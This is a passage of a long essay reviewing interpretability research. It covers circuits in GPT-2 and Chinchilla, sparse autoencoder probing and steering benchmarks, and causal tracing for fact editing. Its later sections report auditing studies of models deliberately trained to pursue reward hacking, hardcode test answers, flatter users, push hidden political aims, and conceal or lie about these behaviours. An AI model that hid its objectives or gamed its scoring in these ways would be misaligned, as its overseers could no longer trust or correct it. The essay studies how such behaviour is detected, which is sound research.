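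The effect was absent early in training and appeared as the models learned. It was strongest for tokens whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, such as numbers, dates and punctuation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones.

If this is right, the next layer may remove a feature that an autoencoder finds in the residual stream. This favours tools that cover several layers, such as the cross-layer transcoders behind attribution graphs. Circuit research on GPT-2 may also be a poor guide to newer models, since GPT-2 is one of the two model families that lack the effect.

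### What happened in a 70-billion-parameter model

Researchers found most early circuits in small models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same tools on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to the right letter. They couldn't have studied this in a small model, because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the large one did so 68% of the time.

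Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. When they patched the outputs of all 45 from one question into another with a different correct letter, the model mostly gave the first question's letter.

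The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads. Earlier heads brought information about the right answer to the end of the prompt, and the correct letter heads used it to attend to the letter in front of that answer and copy the letter to the output. Other heads were less general and mostly attended to one fixed letter, whatever the answer was.

So the tools for finding components worked in a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. Working out what the components represent was harder. The researchers could compress the signals that the correct letter heads use to find their target into three dimensions without harming performance. They guessed that these signals mean something like "the second item in a list", and tested the guess by changing the format of the questions:

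| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators between answers, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | The compressed signals recovered a third to half of the loss |
| Numbers instead of letters | The model itself did badly, and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute |

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the identified components did worse when the format changed slightly. That happened when the labels changed, but not when the punctuation or the introduction changed. The poor result with numbers as labels is hard to blame on the explanation alone, because Chinchilla itself did poorly on that version of the task. The explanation fails most clearly when the labels are random letters. The heads represent position in a list to some extent, but also something specific to A, B, C and D.

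The study also covers only the last part of the process. Lieberum and colleagues picked six subjects in which Chinchilla does well and didn't try to explain how it determines the correct answers. They call the manual work "very labor intensive". Attribution graphs have since automated much of the tracing, but people still have to interpret the results.

### When several explanations fit

Even a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. Suppose a network has to say yes when exactly one of two switches is on. The switches are a and b, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and the network has four neurons:

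p = ReLU(a + b)

q = ReLU(a + b − 1)

r = ReLU(a − b)

s = ReLU(b − a)

It says yes if p − 2q + r + s is greater than 0.5:

| a, b | p − 2q | r + s | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The network gets every answer right with only p and q, or with only r and s. A researcher who keeps p and q concludes that it checks for "at least one, but not both", while one who keeps r and s concludes that it checks for "a without b, or b without a". Each has found half of what the network does, which Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reveal because the network still works with either pair removed.

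A single neuron can be ambiguous too. In the circuit made of p and q, p is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many switches are on. We can interpret these values in two ways that both fit all four inputs. We can read any value above 0 as "at least one is on", or we can read 1 as "exactly one is on" and 0 and 2 as "no", in which case p alone already gives the answer.

Patching can distinguish between the two readings. If only a is on, p is 1 and q is 0. Replacing p with its value from a run with both switches on changes p to 2. The circuit should still output yes if the first reading is right, but no if the second is. It calculates 2 − 0 = 2 and outputs yes, so the second reading is wrong.

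Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that interventions don't always single out one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found many circuits that solved the task perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that respond to interventions as each algorithm's steps would. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, each in several places in the same network.

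With so few possible inputs, there are few cases where two explanations could predict different results. Larger tasks give researchers more ways to tell explanations apart, but larger networks also have more possible explanations. Nobody can check them all in a language model, so we don't know how often more than one would fit.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that helps someone predict or control a model may be enough for that purpose, but understanding how the model works requires stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence that agree. In practice, having more than one explanation matters most when they lead to different predictions about an untested case.

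### Scores that depend on the ablation

To test a circuit, researchers have to replace the rest of the network with something, and their choice affects the result. One reason is the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda studied. When researchers remove a head whose output goes straight to the end of the model, the change in the answer's score is

(k − 1) × L + k × D

where L is the original score, D is the change in the head's direct effect, and k is the amount by which rescaling amplifies what remains. Suppose L is 10 and the head contributed 0.5, so D is −0.5. If k is 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 and the head appears helpful. If k is 1.06, the score rises by 0.07 and the head appears slightly harmful.

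The value of k depends on the kind of ablation. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most. They found that k was above 1 in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros. For another head in the same model, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the right answer's score even though the head had been contributing to it. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros or holding the rescaling fixed.

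The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit therefore applies to only one kind of ablation. Other replacements could give a different figure, and two circuits' scores are hard to compare unless the researchers removed the rest of the network in the same way.

### Are learned features the model's own?

Another problem with circuits built from learned features is that the features can change from one training run to the next. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well but contain different features, they can't both be the one correct list of what the model represents.

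The way researchers train autoencoders can even favour the wrong dictionary, or list of features. Suppose a model is given red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and represents colour and shape separately. Each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. A dictionary containing red, blue, square and circle can rebuild every activation perfectly, but so can a dictionary of the same size containing the four combinations.

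For a red square, the first dictionary uses two features of strength 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2λ. The second uses only "red square", whose direction has length √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, although the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

Features could also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned, since those patterns partly survive even in a network with random weights. Bricken and colleagues' control with shuffled weights is evidence against this for their one-layer transformer, but the result may not hold for larger models, so researchers should repeat the control on those.

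Unstable features can still be useful. If suppressing a feature changes the output as an attribution graph predicts, the feature captures something the model uses, even if another dictionary would divide it up differently. But this result supports only one step in one explanation. It doesn't show that the dictionary lists the model's basic units.

### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

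Hendrycks and Hiscott's most general objection is that an explanation short enough to hold in mind is probably too short to capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago.

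They add that a summary keeps the general pattern and loses the exceptions. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks are often in those cases. A short explanation could therefore be right in almost every case and still be useless for safety.

The first part of the argument is convincing if the goal is to summarise a whole model in a paragraph. It doesn't rule out short explanations of particular behaviours, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the last digit of a sum. An explanation also doesn't have to be short enough to memorise. Olah compares a network to a large database, which has too many entries to memorise but is understandable because it is organised.

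Olah hopes that features are organised in a similar way. Some neurons in language models, for example, seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language. A model with such a feature for each of 1,000 tokens in each of 50 languages would have 50,000 of them, but a researcher could describe them all with one rule and two lists. He also hopes to find larger structures by mapping which features are most strongly connected. In vision models, related neurons turned out to be close together on such a map.

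Olah describes these ideas as very speculative. Most of his examples come from vision models, because superposition makes similar structure harder to find in language models. The ideas also address only half of the objection, because a rule that covers 50,000 features makes a model easier to describe but doesn't explain the features that break the rule.

Explanations would also be more useful if researchers could reuse them. Sun and Toneva developed an automatic test of whether two models solve a task in the same way, without having to describe the method. They create variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, so the variants should still use the same algorithm. If a model's activations resemble the other model's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants, the two models probably share an algorithm. The score is near 1 when the test can't tell them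 apart and near 0 when it can.

They first tried this on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. The average score between a sorting model and a counting model was 0.01, while pairs of models using different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, so the test also detected partial similarity.

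On the task with Mary and John, similarity scores averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models and 0.92 among Pythia models, but only 0.13 between the two families. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters seem to use the same algorithm, so researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one. But an explanation of GPT-2 wouldn't apply to Pythia, and the results therefore support a limited form of the universality that Olah hopes for.

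This automates a comparison, but people still have to supply the explanation. For the Mary and John task, Sun and Toneva used circuits that other researchers had already found, because they needed to know which parts they could safely change. They say that interpreting a circuit still takes a lot of manual work, and that a search for the circuit behind next-token prediction in general might return the whole model.

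Olah expects that AI systems may eventually have to do much of this work, but he would prefer people to do it if possible. An AI that audits other AIs might itself be untrustworthy, and its mistakes might coincide with those of other safety methods. As a compromise, he suggests using AI to speed up the research and having people verify the important parts. Barez and colleagues likewise propose guardrails for automated interpretability. Verification would then become the bottleneck, and would be hardest for the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

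Top-down methods compress even more than circuit explanations do. An honesty score reduces a model's whole state to one number, which can easily miss an unusual kind of lie. Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that a monitor isn't meant to explain the model. But if missing rare cases makes an explanation useless for safety, it should count against a monitor too.

### Predicting the exceptions

The way to test circuit explanations against these objections is to use them to make difficult predictions. One group of researchers would write a program expressing their explanation of how an ordinary large model does a task. A second group, who hadn't seen the explanation, would then invent unusual versions of the task. Lieberum and colleagues mention one example, a multiple-choice question with the labels 1, 2, C and D. The first group would have to predict the model's answers in advance, including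 its mistakes.

A circuit explanation that accounted for what the network does would also predict what happens when someone removes a component, including which later parts compensate and by how much. If those predictions held up under several kinds of ablation, the explanation wouldn't depend on any one of them.

Testing the circuit's predictions requires a simple baseline, such as the assumption that the model handles each new question just as it handled the most similar old one. If the circuit's predictions were no more accurate than the baseline's on the unusual questions, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right that the explanation had left out the cases that matter. If they were much more accurate, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be wrong, at least about that task.

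Several groups should work independently, using autoencoders from different training runs. It matters little if their explanations differ but predict the same answers, and if the predictions differ too, the experiment would show which explanation is better. Repeating the experiment on increasingly large models, and recording how many hours of human work each explanation takes, would show whether automation is keeping up with model size.

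## Which approach detects and changes behaviour better?

An incomplete explanation can still be useful, so researchers have also compared interpretability tools on practical tasks. Most of these comparisons test how well a tool detects a concept in a model's activations or steers the model's behaviour, and simple methods have mostly done best. A linear probe is usually among the best detectors, and few methods steer better than a well-written prompt. However, the mechanistic method tested is nearly always a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and none of the benchmarks below tests a circuit.

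### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help detect users who want a model to do something harmful. Nobody knows a model's true features, so researchers can't check the features an SAE finds against them. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a real advance, they should already make some useful task easier.

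The researchers picked a task on which they expected SAEs to do better. A linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that uses only a few learned features has fewer chances to do this, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The training set contained harmless requests and harmful ones, some of which included jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's safety training). It also contained harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises, so a detector that had only learned to recognise dangerous words or familiar jailbreaks would have failed.

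A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones (guessing gives 0.5). A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

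One reason is that the SAEs lost relevant information. Training a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Another possible reason is that "harmful intent" is a mixture of many concepts, which even a perfect dictionary wouldn't capture in a few features. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell how much each explanation contributes.

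The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before comparing the methods. The linear probe therefore benefited from the correction of a problem that the SAEs had revealed, so the final scores understate how useful the SAEs were.

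### Probing 113 datasets

Harmful intent might just have been a bad choice of task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The study mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already has five ordinary probing methods. For each dataset, this person tries every method on the validation data and uses the best one on the test data. Adding a method can make the result worse. If logistic regression scores 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data, the person will choose the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test data.

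With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe performed best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers rare, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these cases. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

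Some of these failures came from the choice of features. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the eight features that best separated the training examples included one that responded to mentions of living rooms and another that responded to objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the changed examples by 0.024.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled the researchers, then disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. For example, Anthropic researchers had found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse related to biology when the probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. According to Smith and colleagues, this advantage isn't consistent when SAEs are compared with an ordinary probe that can also read the whole prompt.

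The two studies are less independent than they seem, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both, and both relied mainly on Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. But the experiments on Llama used SAEs from another group, so a flaw in Gemma Scope probably isn't the whole explanation. DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority after these results, though it still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

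### AxBench: detection and steering on the same concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared how well different methods detect and change behaviour at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and had a language model write examples with and without each concept. Most methods had 144 training examples per concept.

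The steering test measured how well each method could make the model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A single 0 makes the overall score 0, as when an answer talks about the bridge but ignores the instruction.

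These are the averages over all four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning that changes activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning that changes weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
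| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting and fine-tuning beat both families at steering. Prompting scored higher on the larger model, with 1.075 at layer 20 compared with 0.731 at the same layer of the smaller one. The best internal method was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed themselves.

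The difference between averages, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied for first place at detection. But a classifier that only counted words was nearly as good, so vocabulary was enough to spot most of these concepts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these methods would detect something like deception, which has no vocabulary of its own.

The results also don't clearly favour top-down methods. Zou and colleagues' linear artificial tomography steered worse than the SAEs. Wu and colleagues paired its examples at random, which may have put it at a disadvantage because the two examples in a pair could differ in topic as well as in the concept.

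A good detector is not necessarily good at steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst methods for steering, much as logistic regression had been in Zou and colleagues' experiments on utility. Using labelled examples to choose an SAE feature greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering.

The SAEs had a disadvantage too, because their labels came from an automatic system that often describes individual words and misses more abstract concepts. Turning up a mislabelled feature will produce the wrong concept. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that concepts taken from SAE features are often very narrow and that AxBench doesn't organise them by subject or level of detail. The ranking might differ for broad traits such as honesty.

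### How later results changed the ranking

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead chose SAE features that were active on Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with a given topic, such as "baseball". On Gemma 2 9B, features for topics from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

This shows that some SAE features steer models much better than AxBench suggested, but not that researchers can find a good feature for any concept they choose, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag. Prompting also scored higher on their topics than on AxBench's, so some of the improvement may come from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

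Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied why prompts work so well. They ran the same text with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method instead calculates how strongly to steer at each token:

new activation = a + α × ReLU(w · a + b) × z

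Here a is the original activation, z is the steering vector and α sets the overall strength. The vector w and the number b are learned. If w · a + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the method adds 2αz at the first token and nothing at the second.

A-PSR, a version that does this at every layer, learns to imitate the activations that a successful prompt produces. At layer 20 in AxBench, it scored 0.871 on the 2B model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. HyperSteer, which trains a separate network to produce steering vectors, had already beaten prompting by about 0.01 to 0.02. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore found a better way to steer the model by studying what happens inside it, without needing a circuit.

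A-PSR's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of instruction. In a test of formatting instructions on Gemma 2 9B, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Combining a prompt with a single-layer version of A-PSR succeeded 93.1% of the time, with almost no loss of coherence.

AxBench measures only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, and compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. This table shows four of the methods on the 2B model, with changes measured on the same scale of 0 to 2 as before. The last column uses prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish:

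| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

A-PSR made the concept appear more strongly in answers than prompting did, but those answers followed the instructions less closely. When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, every activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage. The average gives every side effect equal weight, and some methods beat prompting on particular abilities.

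Steering can still do things that a prompt can't easily do. Developers can adjust its strength continuously and push a concept further than a prompt does. A prompt would also have been a poor substitute in the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, since a model that is told it isn't being tested might become more suspicious. All the results in these tables come from two fairly small 2024 models, so they may not apply to current frontier models.

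### Steering that helps on average and fails on many inputs

An average can hide cases in which steering has the wrong effect. If a vector raises the score for the desired behaviour by 3 on seven inputs and lowers it by 2 on three others, the average change is still +1.5.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Tan and colleagues made steering vectors for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B by subtracting average activations. The effect of the vectors varied greatly between inputs, and on a significant portion of them it was the opposite of what the researchers intended. Part of the reason was that the models favour particular answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even when the training data is balanced.

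Some behaviours were also much easier to steer than others, and these were largely the same in both models. This suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour, or on the examples used to represent it, than on the model. The vectors had less effect when the researchers added other instructions to the prompt. They generalised best where developers need them least, in cases where the model already showed the desired behaviour without steering.

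*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of prompt for collecting the activations. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, but the effect varied a lot between examples and was often the reverse of the intended one. No kind of prompt was clearly the best.

They also found that steering worked better when the differences averaged to make a vector pointed in similar directions. Each difference is between an example with the behaviour and one without it. If two differences are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their average, (1, 0), describes both well. If they are (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is the same but leaves out the larger component of each. Developers can therefore check a vector's training examples to predict how well it will steer before relying on it. If the differences point in very different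 directions, that would also count against the top-down assumption that the behaviour has a single direction.

### Where a model recalls a fact and where to edit it

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour permanently by editing its weights. Mechanistic work should be especially helpful for this, because finding where a fact is stored seems like a natural first step towards changing it.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for this location with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

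1. Run the model normally and save its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run while restoring one activation, or a few neighbouring ones, to the saved values, and measure how much more likely "Seattle" becomes.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 80% in the normal run and 10% in the noisy one. If restoring one activation raises it to 45%, that recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

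The researchers found a strong effect in the MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name. They concluded that these layers help recall facts about the subject. They developed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer so that the model gives a different answer about the same subject. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that they had found the right layers.

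Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where the tracing effect is largest. They found essentially no such relationship. Edits could succeed in layers where the tracing effect was small, and the tracing results did not help them choose the best layer. They also tried other kinds of edits, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The tracing effect was related to success for one kind, but even there, the choice of layer predicted success much better.

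One likely reason is that tracing shows which activations carry the information the model normally uses, whereas an edit only has to give a new answer the highest score. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle" and layer 15 adds nothing to the score of any city. Tracing would identify layer 6. But editing layer 15 to add 5 to the score of "Rome" would make the model answer "Rome", even though layer 15 never stored the original fact.

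This is a serious problem for the idea that developers can learn how to change a computation by locating it. It is less serious for circuit research in general, because causal tracing shows which parts of a network are important, but not what each part does or how the parts work together. With a full explanation, researchers might be able to predict which edits will succeed, but they would have to demonstrate this.

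### What the defeat of sparse autoencoders implies

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott use DeepMind's SAE result on harmful intent as evidence that mechanistic interpretability in general has failed. But SAEs are only one mechanistic tool. Wang and colleagues found their circuit in GPT-2 small without them, and induction heads were also explained without them.

The benchmarks also use SAEs in a top-down way. They use one or a few features to detect a concept or push the model towards it, without looking at how the features affect each other. The results therefore show that SAEs are usually not the best source of directions for top-down tasks, but they don't test whether SAE features are good building blocks for a circuit.

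The results are also relevant to circuits. Smith and colleagues are doubtful about transcoders too, and attribution graphs depend on them. If a dictionary loses information that matters for recognising harmful requests, a graph built from similar features could miss part of how the model responds to such requests.

In an intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas by swapping features for Texas with features for China. A commenter in *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum discussion of the AI Frontiers essay, points out that the swap required multiplying the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2. If the features separated the two concepts cleanly, setting the Texas features to zero should be enough to remove Texas. The intervention still changed the answer as the graph predicted, but such large multipliers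 suggest that the features don't capture the concepts completely.

The benchmarks also leave out much of what mechanistic researchers are trying to achieve. A probe could detect every harmful request without explaining why a model refuses one and complies with another. AxBench supplies the list of concepts in advance, so a method gets no credit for finding something nobody thought to look for. Even the broader tests Yang and colleagues used can miss side effects they weren't designed to measure.

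### A fair contest for circuits

Kantamneni and colleagues mention a few studies in which SAEs did help, but note that each examined a single example in detail and that the baselines varied in rigour. In one of these studies, Marks and colleagues (2024) used circuits made of SAE features to find and remove bias in classifiers, which comes closer to testing circuits than the benchmarks do.

A better comparison would test circuits and directions on the same task. Suppose a model tends to agree with users who make false claims. One team would trace the circuit that produces this behaviour and change as few parts of it as possible. A second would find a direction for flattery and subtract it, and a third would use only prompts and fine-tuning. All three teams would get the same examples and the same number of working hours.

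The organisers would then test the models on claims, subjects and languages that none of the teams had seen. They would measure how often each model still accepts false claims and whether it has started rejecting true ones, since a model that rejects every claim would otherwise get a perfect score. They should report both the average effect of each change and the share of inputs on which it backfires, and run the same broad tests for side effects on every model. To compare detection, each team would have to predict from the activations, before the model answers, whether it will accept a false claim.

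The circuit team should have the greatest advantage on inputs where steering backfires, because it could check whether the model uses different parts to process them. Tracing a circuit would be worth the extra effort in practice if the team's changes worked on those inputs and did less damage elsewhere. If a direction or a prompt did just as well in a fraction of the time, the remaining reasons to trace circuits would be explanation and discovery.

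## Can either approach find or rule out problems nobody specified?

Mechanistic methods should have their clearest advantage in discovery. To train a probe for deception, researchers must first think of deception and collect examples of it. They can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing a concept in advance, so it can find one that nobody had thought to look for.

The contrast isn't absolute. Lu and colleagues found the assistant axis without specifying it in advance, but they chose the 275 roles and could only find differences among them. Users of a dictionary also decide which text to run through the model, which of the millions of features to look at, and which of those are alarming.

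### A model with a secret objective

One way to test whether a tool finds unknown problems is to plant a problem and keep it secret from the people using the tool. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

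Only some of the teams could use a sparse autoencoder, and one of these won. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the winning team had one member in New York, who finished before their teammates on the Pacific coast started work. New York is three hours ahead, so the search probably took no more than a few hours. The teammates then formed a separate team, which did less well.

Nanda considers this one of the field's best results, and finding a concealed objective so fast is impressive. But if the Pacific team had the same autoencoder, the autoencoder can't be the reason one person was so much faster. Skill and luck matter a lot with so few teams, and nobody can play the game again after learning the answer.

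AI agents can play the auditing game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that can chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run of the game, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent then asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water.

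The agent solved the 2025 game only 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because it stuck with an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. That supports the case for looking inside the model, but an outside auditor may not have the training data. Anthropic had also used the same game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be too high.

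### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool can be good at finding one objective and useless for finding others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The researchers implanted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of training to stop each model from confessing.

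An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most setups, use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without access to the model's internals. In all three, a second language model wrote many varied prompts that, for example, started the test model's answer or made the test model write the user's next message.

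Tools that use the model's internals did much worse overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models given the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into scores for possible next tokens, brought little benefit on any type of model.

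The agent's success rate was lowest with the top-down tool, falling to 22.3% when the agent could steer models towards honesty. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

Even so, an autoencoder sometimes turned up what the agent had missed. One behaviour was criticising AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The table shows how often the agent found it in one of the models trained on documents:

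| Tool | Uses internals? | Successes in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a language model trained to describe activations in words) | Yes | 14 |
| Answer openings written by a second model | No | 15 |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a second model | No | 15 |

The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, which nobody had told it to do. A dictionary of features is supposed to provide this kind of lead. But trying many prompts worked better, because a model that criticises regulation will eventually do so if enough prompts bring up the subject.

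The agent also failed to follow up on useful evidence. In the model that hardcoded answers, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of their tools, so the results depend on the agent's skill as well as the tools.

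### When the model gives no explanation, or a false one

If a model will explain its own behaviour when asked, an interpretability tool has little to add. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this with 720 small models that make yes-or-no decisions. Each model follows a planted rule that uses up to four of ten facts in its input. For example, a model might output yes only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain the real rule, some to give no explanation, and others to state a false rule based on unrelated facts, such as whether the user is authorised.

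Zhong and colleagues also worked out how much a tool can help in principle. If I is the information it gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already has from the examples and any explanation, then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

If the model has already explained its rule fully, a tool adds no information (I = 0) and can't improve accuracy. If the tool adds 0.005 nats (the nat is a unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

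An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. When models explained their decisions truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools were gradient methods, which estimate how much the decision would change if each fact changed slightly. These methods raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

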